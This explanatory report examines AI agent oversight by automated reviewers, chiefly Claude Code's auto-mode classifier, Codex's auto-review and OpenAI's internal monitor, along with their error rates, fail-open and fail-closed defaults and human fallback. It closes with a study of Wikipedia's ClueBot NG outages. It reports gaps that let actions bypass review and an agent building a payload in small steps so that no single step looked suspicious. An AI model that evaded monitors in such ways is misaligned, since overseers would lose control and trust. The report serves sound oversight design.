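# Reliance on automated reviewers in AI oversight, and what people can take over when they fail

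## What is an automated reviewer, and in what ways can it fail?

An automated reviewer is software that judges items one at a time and passes, blocks or escalates (hands to a person) each one. An item may be an email, an edit to an encyclopedia, a change to a program, or an action that an AI system is about to take. The human fallback is the people who take over the judging when the software stops or cannot decide. Organisations install automated reviewers mostly because more items arrive than their staff can read, so nobody can assume that the staff could take the work back.

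In AI oversight, the items under review usually come from agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. The program around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and can include approval checkpoints. An automated reviewer may work at such a checkpoint or read the agent's logs afterwards.

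### How one request passes through review

A programmer at the AI company Anthropic told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a shared store of code). The agent listed the branches on the company's server, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones, and asked to run a command that would delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this case from the company's incident log and describes the checks that such a request now goes through in Claude Code, its coding agent.

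Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, explains that fixed rules apply first. The user's own rules allow or refuse some commands outright, and the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder mostly without further checks. Deleting branches on a shared server matches none of these rules, so the request goes to the automated reviewer, a second language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

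The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A fast stage answers only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags a request, a slower stage reasons about the same request and makes the final decision. Anthropic expects the classifier to block this deletion because the instruction was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

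The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to decide.

An audit is the last check, and it happens after the action has been taken. Someone reads the logs or the recorded code changes and undoes whatever should not have been allowed. Each layer checks only what the earlier layers did not decide. A command that a fixed rule allows never reaches the classifier, and no person sees a command the classifier allows until the audit, if there is one.

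### Measuring a reviewer

The catch rate is the share of bad items that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that it stops. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies these two error types to monitors of language models. Many reviewers compute a score for each item and stop the item when its score crosses a threshold. With a stricter threshold, a reviewer misses fewer bad items but raises more false alarms.

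This trade-off was large in a test of Anthropic's two stages. The fast stage alone stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The table applies these rates to an invented workload of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Its fractional counts are averages over many such workloads.

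| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions stopped, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| All alarms | 858 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five alarms in six are false. That looks like poor work, but the reviewer is wrong about only one harmless action in 250. The trouble is that there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a tiny share of the harmless ones outnumbers nearly all of the harmful ones. If *b* is the share of items that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

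share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half of the alarms to be real in this workload, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,200. If only one action in 100,000 were harmful, the same two-stage reviewer would raise about 480 alarms for each real one. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field had still not taken it into account: most machine-learning detectors had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and a rare few reached one in a thousand.

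Of the two rates behind the table, the false-alarm rate is more reliable. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but misses on only 52, because it had to wait for agents to attempt something dangerous in real sessions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

A false alarm rate per action can also understate how often the work stops. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak information, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless tool calls. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. But an episode consists of many calls, and 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. If every flag halted the session until a person had looked, all of those episodes would be interrupted.

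It also matters how long a bad item stands before someone undoes it (the time to correction) and how many bad items stand uncorrected at a given moment (the exposure). If the workload in the table arrives every day, the two-stage reviewer misses 1.7 harmful actions a day. If an audit takes a week to find each one, about 12 stand uncorrected at any time, compared with 70 if there were no reviewer. Faster correction helps only when the harm can be undone, as when a deleted branch is restored from a copy. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so only the catch rate matters for that kind of harm.

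Backlog is the number of items waiting for a judgement. It grows whenever items arrive faster than reviewers can judge them. A person who can judge 400 escalated items a day but receives 500 is 100 behind after one day and 500 behind after five.

### Five conditions that count as failure

A reviewer can go wrong in at least five ways, and they differ a good deal in who notices and when.

An automated reviewer can stop returning verdicts because its server crashes or the network drops. The software that asked for the verdict can detect this in seconds. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, gives an outside checker ten seconds by default and then treats the silence as a failure, according to its *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation. A person will find out as quickly only if someone has connected an alarm to that timeout. Researchers can also use an unplanned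 stop as a natural experiment, comparing the same system with and without its reviewer.

When a reviewer blocks everything, its users notice because their work stops. On 31 January 2009, Google's search engine attached the warning "This site may harm your computer" to almost every result worldwide, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). Someone updating the list of dangerous sites by hand had entered a single slash, which matched every address. The episode lasted about 40 minutes, according to Martin's *Google confesses to human error* (2009).

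A reviewer that fails in the opposite way, by passing everything, draws no complaints. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, lets a project require certain automated checks before anyone merges a change (adds it to the main code). But according to GitHub's *status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success", so the merge can go ahead even if the project requires that job. Someone who tracks the number of blocks is most likely to notice the failure. If a reviewer normally raises 48 alarms a day, spread evenly, it should raise six in three hours, so three hours without an alarm would be suspicious. If it normally raises one a month, it could be broken for about three months before the lack of alarms looked odd. Staff can find the failure sooner by submitting an item they know is bad. If nobody runs such a test or notices the missing alarms, the failure will go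 undiscovered until there is an audit or the damage becomes apparent.

In a silent failure, which is harder to see, the reviewer keeps running and blocking things but misses a whole class of cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Daily alarm counts would not reveal such a gap, because the other classes still trigger alarms.

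A reviewer can also end up in this condition when the work it judges changes. *CURA* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that operate computers, reports that the monitor's false alarm rate tripled when it judged the work of a different and stronger agent with its threshold unchanged. Staff would probably notice three times as many false alarms, but a change of agent that lowered the catch rate instead would look like an improvement, at least for a while.

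A second check does not always help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that monitors built as agents share the reliability limits of the agents they supervise. If an auditor uses a similar model to the reviewer's, it may miss the same item for the same reason, which engineers call a common-mode failure. An independent auditor or whoever is harmed must then discover the error, which may take months or never happen.

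Finally, some actions may never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.236 of Claude Code, auto mode left in force any user rule that allowed a tool called Monitor, and a rule covering the whole tool let its commands run without the classifier's review. The classifier itself was not faulty, and the gap would not have appeared in its logs or changed its measured catch rate. To find such a gap, someone has to think to compare the list of all actions with the list of reviewed actions.

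### What the system does when the reviewer stops

When an automated reviewer stops giving verdicts, the surrounding system still has to handle the next item. It can fail open, which lets items through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks them. The third default is handover, in which people judge the items until the reviewer returns.

Kubernetes has a setting for choosing between the first two. "Ignore" lets a request continue when the checker does not respond, and "Fail", the default, rejects it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as a design flaw. It attributes the flaw to a wish to keep the product working and its running costs low, and says it gives administrators a false sense of security.

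A system can have several defaults at once, and its owners may not know which one applies where. GitHub's *troubleshooting required status checks* describes two outcomes for a required check that did not run. If a filter on file names skipped the whole workflow, the check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. If a condition inside the workflow skipped a single job, that job counts as a success. Claude Code also mixes its defaults, though more deliberately. It denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict. If the classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work, the helper's report goes through with a note advising verification. After repeated blocks, Claude Code hands over to a person, except in an unattended run, where the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with other things.

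The default also determines whether users notice that a reviewer has stopped. With fail-open, everything passes and users have no reason to report a problem, whereas with fail-closed, everything is blocked and they report it at once. The right default for a given kind of work depends on how serious harm would be compared with delay. But any default takes effect only when the system detects that a verdict is missing. It doesn't help when a reviewer passes everything or misses a class of cases, because that reviewer still returns verdicts as usual.

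### Fallback capacity

Handing work over to people succeeds only if they can do it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and one concern Reid and colleagues list is that oversight saturates faster than humans can intervene. Fallback capacity therefore has to cover both how many items people can judge in a given time and how many of the bad ones they catch.

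If a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the 10,000 daily actions, they would get through 960 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take eleven people. Two people would cover less than a fifth. The rest would join the backlog or go through unchecked, unless someone reduced the number of incoming actions so that two people could keep up, which is called load shedding.

A team of eleven reviewers may still catch few harmful actions. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. Anthropic was arguing for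 its classifier, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so a professional guarding a live system might well do better. At the 13.6% rate, a team of eleven would stop between one and two of the ten harmful actions on average. Two people who reviewed only a fifth of the items but caught 90% of the harmful actions they saw would stop about as many.

The quality of human review can also fall for reasons other than the length of a session. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, and it affects people who work alongside an automated reviewer that is usually right. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, would weaken a fallback team between outages, when nobody has a reason to test them.

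## Where does the oversight of AI systems now depend on automated reviewers?

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks those commands instead. Auto mode launched as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), when Anthropic's own *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic has since extended the default to every plan, and on 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

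Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of the prompts, which suggests that many clicked without reading. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one action in a thousand were harmful, as in the invented workload above. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and from usage data showing that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with the permission prompts switched off. In those sessions, the classifier does not replace a human reviewer.

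Other coding tools also use automated reviewers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still sends approval requests to the user by default, but offers an automated reviewer as an option. By April, most usage of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI was with that option, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

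### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

The user's own rules still apply first, but auto mode suspends the broadest of them, such as a rule that lets any Python program run. An agent can do almost anything through a Python program, and such a rule would let it do so without review by the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend can't be complete.

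Reading and most edits in the working folder also bypass the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can inspect and undo them later through version control, which keeps a record of every change. Edits to certain settings files do go to the classifier, because an agent that could change those files freely might loosen its own permissions.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and tasks that the agent hands to helper agents. The exceptions include commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a home directory or a whole disk, which fixed rules handle instead. The classifier also doesn't review individual tool calls in Code Mode, a feature in which the agent writes a program that calls several tools. It reads the program once before the program runs, so it can't assess a call whose details the program works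 out only while running.

The classifier's instructions list actions to block, including sending private data to outside services, deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logs, and merging code that no person has approved. An exception applies if the user asked for the action, but Anthropic counts anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. The user's permission must also name the specific danger. A user who writes "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) has not authorised it until they name the branch. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, no permission is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

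Users can forbid actions in the same way, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for such instructions in the conversation each time it reviews an action. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that the prohibition can disappear along with the message that contained it. If that happened, the user would get no warning. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

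### What the classifier reads, and what it costs to run

Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the classifier. It withholds the results because a web page or file could contain text written to manipulate whoever reads it. A separate filter scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if anything looks hostile. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, a list of what is unsaved.

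Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. When it could also read the agent's text and the command results, it did worse on overreaching actions. When it could read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The inputs Anthropic chose still leave out useful information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

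The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable, or an organisation's policy excludes it, Claude Code normally uses the model already running the session. The agent and its reviewer are then the same model, which makes it more likely that both fail for the same reason.

Anthropic can check this many actions because the fast stage settles most of them with a single word. The slower stage gets almost the same text, so the server can reuse most of the fast stage's computation. Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens (the units of text that models process) per tool call, but gives no percentage. In August, it stopped charging subscribers on its main plans for these tokens. When Claude Code sends a check as a separate request, the check also delays the action by a round trip to the server.

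### How often the classifier errs

The 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate discussed earlier come from Anthropic's launch tests. According to Anthropic, the 52 dangerous actions in those tests came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The sample therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier is also more likely to miss such actions, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

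The classifier had lower miss rates in other tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data in the same launch tests, and 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had kept some other attacks secret, and the stronger classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

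Artificial attacks are probably easier to recognise than real overreach, because an agent that oversteps is usually trying to do what the user wanted. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real work. Its August announcement includes no new measurement on real overreaching actions, so the 17% is still the most relevant figure, although the classifier has changed since it was measured.

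Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode in those months, and Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when changing live systems, where mistakes do the most damage. Users who followed that advice would have made manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

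### When Claude Code gets no verdict, or too many refusals

Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action if the classifier that should check it returns no verdict. Anthropic lists the usual causes: too many requests, an overloaded server, a timeout or a lost connection. The agent normally tries again after a few seconds and can keep reading and editing in the meantime. This default protects the user's files, but it also lets an unrelated fault stop the work. In versions before 2.1.216, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode refused every action it was supposed to check until the login was renewed.

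In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the checking as part of the agent's own requests to its model. If the server doesn't offer this check for a session, Claude Code sends separate requests to a classifier, so another automated reviewer takes over before any person gets involved. If the server offers the check but returns no verdict for ten responses in a row, Claude Code ends the agent's turn with a warning when a user is present, or ends the run with an error when it is unattended.

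When repeated refusals bring back the manual prompts, however, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action. At launch, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on refusals, which Anthropic called a backstop against an agent that persists after being blocked. Now the agent continues the run without the blocked action.

This change matters because an agent that keeps working can keep trying. Suppose it attempts ten dangerous actions and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. If the run ended after three blocks in a row, the chance would be about 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent often retries something similar and Claude Code instructs it not to work around a block. These figures illustrate why a limit on attempts helps, not how often dangerous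 actions get through in practice.

Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its servers, so that new sessions start with manual prompts. If the company did this for everyone after finding a serious fault, all of its users would have to resume checking at once, including many who were no longer used to it.

### Codex puts a sandbox in front of the reviewer

Codex relies less on its reviewer because the agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area whose limits the computer enforces. Under the usual settings, the agent can edit files in its working folder and run local commands, but it cannot access the internet. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second Codex agent can give that approval instead of the user.

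Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and nobody reviewed them. The other 720 would each have prompted the user, but an automated reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what its reviewer reads. The Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It can therefore check where a job name came from, but it also reads text that an agent or an attacker may have written to persuade it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues don't describe how.

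Codex's automated reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This doesn't show that it is better than Claude Code's reviewer, because OpenAI has not published results on real cases like Anthropic's 52. In artificial attacks through hostile text, Codex's reviewer refused 99.3% of attempts to run code or steal data, but when the test also included deletions and tampering, it refused 90.2%. The researchers often agreed that the additional actions it allowed were too minor to block.

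OpenAI checked for false alarms by comparing the reviewer's decisions with those of its own staff. The reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. A few of these refusals may have been correct if some users approved requests without reading them.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, has tested both products, though Anthropic commissioned the work. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agents would read. In Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with the reviewer on and 19.03% with neither reviewer nor sandbox, so the two together stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all checks off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models, and the result is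 weak evidence that the classifier works. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout does not prove the action is unsafe. The action presumably does not run, since the sandbox stays in place until an approval arrives, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't state what happens to it.

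For anyone worried about a broken reviewer, the main advantage of the sandbox is that its limits would still hold if Codex's reviewer crashed. If the reviewer began to approve everything, the limits would hold only for actions that needed no approval. The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so harm done there needs some other check.

### Automated reviewers inside the laboratories

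AI companies use the same kind of reviewer on their own staff's agents. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code at Anthropic. In one case, an agent there tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

OpenAI has turned on the automated reviewer in its own Codex settings and requires the agent to stay in a sandbox with limited internet access. As another automated check, a model then reviews every code change proposed inside the company. OpenAI tuned this model to raise few false alarms, even though it therefore misses more problems, because it thinks safeguards often fail because they are impractical to use.

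OpenAI also has a monitor that reads its internal coding agents' work afterwards. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, it reads the whole conversation, including the agent's commands, their results and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A classifier that looks only at actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent hid its reasons, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect bad intent behind commands that look harmless.

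IT Brief UK describes an agent that tried to disguise suspicious content by building a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked like a problem. It then switched to an approach that followed the rules. A reviewer who judged each step separately could have approved them all. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. This made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

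Less than 0.1% of the traffic is not covered by this monitor, mostly in custom or local setups, and OpenAI is trying to close the gap. Coverage measures how much of the traffic the monitor reviews, so high coverage does not guarantee a high catch rate. The unmonitored work may also be unusual, in which case it could contain a disproportionate share of the problems.

People at OpenAI see only the conversations that the monitor flags as problematic. They can correct its false alarms, but they can't notice its misses unless someone also reads a sample of the conversations it passed. The monitor and the Codex reviewer have both run on GPT-5.4, which raises the risk that both will fail for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues say that the Codex reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and that this risk needs separate monitoring.

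### Who is there to take over

For customers, the person who would take over is normally whoever started the agent, and that person may not be there. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes when it finished at 5 a.m. During the day he runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

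Some users keep the riskiest decisions for themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. At Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both approaches give people fewer items to judge. The examples come from Anthropic's own success stories, so they may not be typical.

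The table sets out the arrangements described above. "Not stated" means that the developers' descriptions cited here give no answer.

| System | What it reviews | Reviewer | If there is no verdict | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, user present | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tool calls | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | Blocks the action; with server checks, can stop the turn after ten responses without a verdict | The user, after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
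| Claude Code auto mode, unattended | The same | The same | Blocks the action; with server checks, can end the run after ten | Usually nobody until the run is over |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to leave the sandbox | A second Codex agent (GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026) | Not stated; the sandbox stays in place | The user, after 3 refusals in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| Cursor's classifier | Actions that fixed rules and the sandbox don't settle | Model not stated | Not stated | The user |
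| OpenAI's internal monitor | Conversations and actions of internal coding agents, afterwards | GPT-5.4 | Not stated; the actions have already run | OpenAI staff, for flagged cases only; number not stated |
| OpenAI's internal code review | Every proposed code change | A model trained to review code | Not stated | Not stated |

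## What happened when Wikipedia and Grokipedia lost their automated reviewers?

ClueBot NG is a program that finds and undoes vandalism, such as insults and nonsense, on the English-language Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011, the bot went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. Wikipedia stayed open for editing, and volunteers dealt with the vandalism the bot would have removed. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that a language model writes. In April 2026, the software that judges corrections to it stopped giving decisions, and nobody took over.

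### How ClueBot NG judges an edit

Wikipedia publishes most edits as soon as someone saves them. ClueBot NG then checks each edit and can revert it, restoring the earlier version of the page. It usually finishes checking a harmless edit in under a second, while a revert can take ten seconds or more.

Earlier bots used lists of suspect words and hand-written rules, and they caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to *User:ClueBot NG*, the operators' Wikipedia page about the bot. ClueBot NG learns from edits that volunteers have already sorted into vandalism and constructive work. For each word and two-word phrase, it counts how many edits of each kind added it, and uses those counts to work out how strongly it points to vandalism or a constructive edit. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about the edit into a score between 0 and 1.

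The operators decide what false alarm rate they will accept, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. It does this using edits kept out of the training, so the bot can't do well simply by having seen them before. At a false alarm rate of 0.25%, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the catch rate fell to about 40%.

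The table applies both settings to an invented workload of 10,000 edits, 500 of them vandalism.

| | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of 0.1% | Bot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism the bot reverts | 275 | 200 | 0 |
| Vandalism left for people | 225 | 300 | 500 |
| Good edits the bot wrongly reverts | 24 | 10 | 0 |

With the stricter limit, the bot wrongly reverts 14 fewer good edits but leaves 75 more acts of vandalism for people to find. About 95% of its reverts are then correct. That share is far higher than for the two-stage classifier in the earlier example, mainly because bad items are much more common here.

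The more vandalism the bot catches, the more people's work grows when it stops. If its catch rate is *c*, the vandalism left to people rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). With the stricter limit, it rises from 300 to 500, or by a factor of 1.7. With the looser one, it rises by a factor of 2.2. If a bot that caught 90% stopped, people would face ten times their usual load.

The bot's rates in live use differ somewhat from these because a few rules apply after the scoring. Some protect trusted users and people with many edits and few warnings. Another stops the bot from reverting the same person on the same page more than once a day, except on some pages. These rules mainly reduce false alarms, but under the last one, a vandal who repeats an edit will often get past the bot until a person steps in.

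The operators also found that the program that collected training edits produced slightly different data from the one that fed the live bot. They thought this might have made the live bot much less effective than their tests suggested. They fixed the mismatch and retrained the bot, which then worked much better. Wikipedia gives no date for this repair or for the change of limit, so it is unclear how much vandalism the bot was catching in early 2011.

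### Four outages in 2011

Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the four outages as a natural experiment. They mainly measured time to revert, the time between an edit and the later edit that undoes it, but also the share of edits that were reverted at all. They distinguished three kinds of reviewer, which Geiger lists in a post on the study, also titled *When the Levee Breaks*, as bots, people working with software tools and people working without them.

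Bots were the fastest of the three and made the vast majority of their reverts within one minute of the edit, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a research digest in the Wikipedia community's newspaper. While ClueBot NG was down, no other tool could revert edits that quickly, and the median time to revert nearly doubled.

The researchers also found that editors reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages, yet did revert those edits eventually. These findings can both be true if the smaller share reflects an early count. For example, 80 of every 100 bad edits might be gone after an hour with the bot running, but only 60 without it. If 95 are gone after a month in either case, the outage only delayed the reverts. The Signpost reads the result this way, and describes Wikipedia's quality control as resilient but substantially slower without the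 bot.

The study's abstract credits this recovery to "other agents", which could include other bots, while Geiger credits people. People seem the more likely explanation because no other tool could replace the bot's fastest reverts, though other bots may have helped with some of the other reverts.

One of the volunteers' advantages was that ClueBot NG was only one of many checks. Vaseva and Müller-Birn (2020) arrange these checks by how automated they are and how quickly they respond. Software filters come first and can reject an edit before Wikipedia publishes it. ClueBot NG is next, followed by people who use tools such as Huggle and Twinkle, people who watch particular pages, and readers who happen to notice something wrong. These later checks were still in place when ClueBot NG went down.

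Most of these checks were well established by 2011. *You shall not publish* (Vaseva, 2019) dates Twinkle to 2007, Huggle to 2008 and the filters to 2009. The filters were meant for obvious and persistent vandalism, such as mass moves of pages to nonsense titles, so that people could work on harder cases. There is no sign that the filters failed along with the bot, so the worst bulk attacks probably never reached the volunteers.

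The job was also fairly easy to take over. Wikipedia shows each edit as a comparison with the previous version, so someone who knows little about a topic can still spot an insult in the middle of a paragraph. Even a working bot missed around half of the vandalism, so volunteers were already doing this work every day and didn't need to be called in or told how to do it.

The study is strong evidence that a handover can work, partly because it covers four outages. A single outage might have coincided with a school holiday or some other change in who was editing. But reverts are an imperfect measure of vandalism. Editors sometimes revert good edits, and false statements that nobody notices are never reverted, so the measured time to revert excludes them. The main findings also don't show what the volunteers would have done with the hours they spent covering for the bot. If they spent less time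 checking sources or writing articles, the outages harmed Wikipedia in ways that a count of reverts would not measure.

### How much more vandalism was on view

For readers, it matters less whether someone will eventually revert a bad edit than how many bad edits are standing when they open a page. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, gives the average value of this exposure:

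exposure = arrival rate of bad edits × mean time to correction.

If vandals make 500 bad edits a day and each one stands for two hours on average, about 42 are on view at any moment. If the average rises to four hours, about 83 are on view. Editors eventually revert all 500 in both cases, so counting reverts would not reveal the difference. The average number on view equals the rate of bad edits multiplied by the average time each one stands, whatever the pattern of arrivals and delays, provided that corrections keep pace with new edits over the long run.

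So if the mean time to revert doubled in 2011, readers saw about twice as much vandalism during the outages, even though editors eventually removed it. But the law applies to the mean, and The Signpost reports the median, the time by which half of the reverts had happened. Geiger and Halfaker refer in their abstract only to the "overall time-to-revert".

The median time to revert a bad edit can double while the mean hardly changes. For example, if a bot reverts two of five bad edits after a minute each, and people revert the others after ten minutes, an hour and 30 days, the median is ten minutes. Without the bot, people take 20 minutes to revert each of the first two, and the median rises to 20 minutes. The mean is about six days in both cases, because the edit that stood for 30 days accounts for nearly all of the total time.

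Wikipedia does have long delays of this kind. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) reports that 16,381 of newcomers' edits to articles were later reverted, and that 12,666 were reverted within 48 hours. If both counts cover the same edits, more than a fifth stood for over two days. Many of the reverted edits were honest mistakes rather than vandalism, and newcomers themselves undid 1,375 of those reverted within 48 hours.

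Hoaxes can last much longer. Vaseva retells the story of a student who, as a joke with his brother, made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia's article on the animal. The name was still there about six years later. By then, several newspapers and a university press book had apparently repeated it, and the article cited one of those newspapers as evidence. A single edit like this adds as much to the total standing time as more than 50,000 edits that each last an hour. A bot that looks for obvious vandalism would probably have missed it even while running.

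The bot's catch rate gives another estimate of the change in the mean. If the bot removes its share of the vandalism almost instantly, and people take the same average time to remove everything else, including the bot's share once it stops, then the mean rises by the same factor as people's workload. That factor is 1.7 or 2.2 at the bot's two settings, so a doubling of the exposure is plausible.

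However, these assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. People probably notice obvious vandalism sooner than subtle vandalism, so the edits the bot would have caught should take them less time than the rest, which would make the true factor lower. The factor would be higher if the extra work delayed people on everything else. It is reasonable to estimate that the outages roughly doubled the amount of vandalism on view, but the median doesn't establish this.

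Little's law also applies to a single class of edits, and the effect of an outage looks much bigger there. In the invented workload, the bot with the stricter limit reverts 200 edits a day. If each stays up for a minute, an average of 0.14 are visible at once, so most of the time there are none on the site. If people have to revert them instead and take an hour on average, about eight are visible at any moment, 60 times as many. The overall increase is much smaller because the total also includes the subtle edits that people were already handling.

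### Do more bots mean faster repairs?

A later study, *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* (Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to conflict with the earlier evidence on the value of bots. It examined 4,473 cases in which someone had detected a quality problem in a Wikipedia article, and found that the number of bots editing the article between detection and resolution had no effect on how long the cleanup took. Cleanup was faster when more people contributed, whether or not they had edited the article before.

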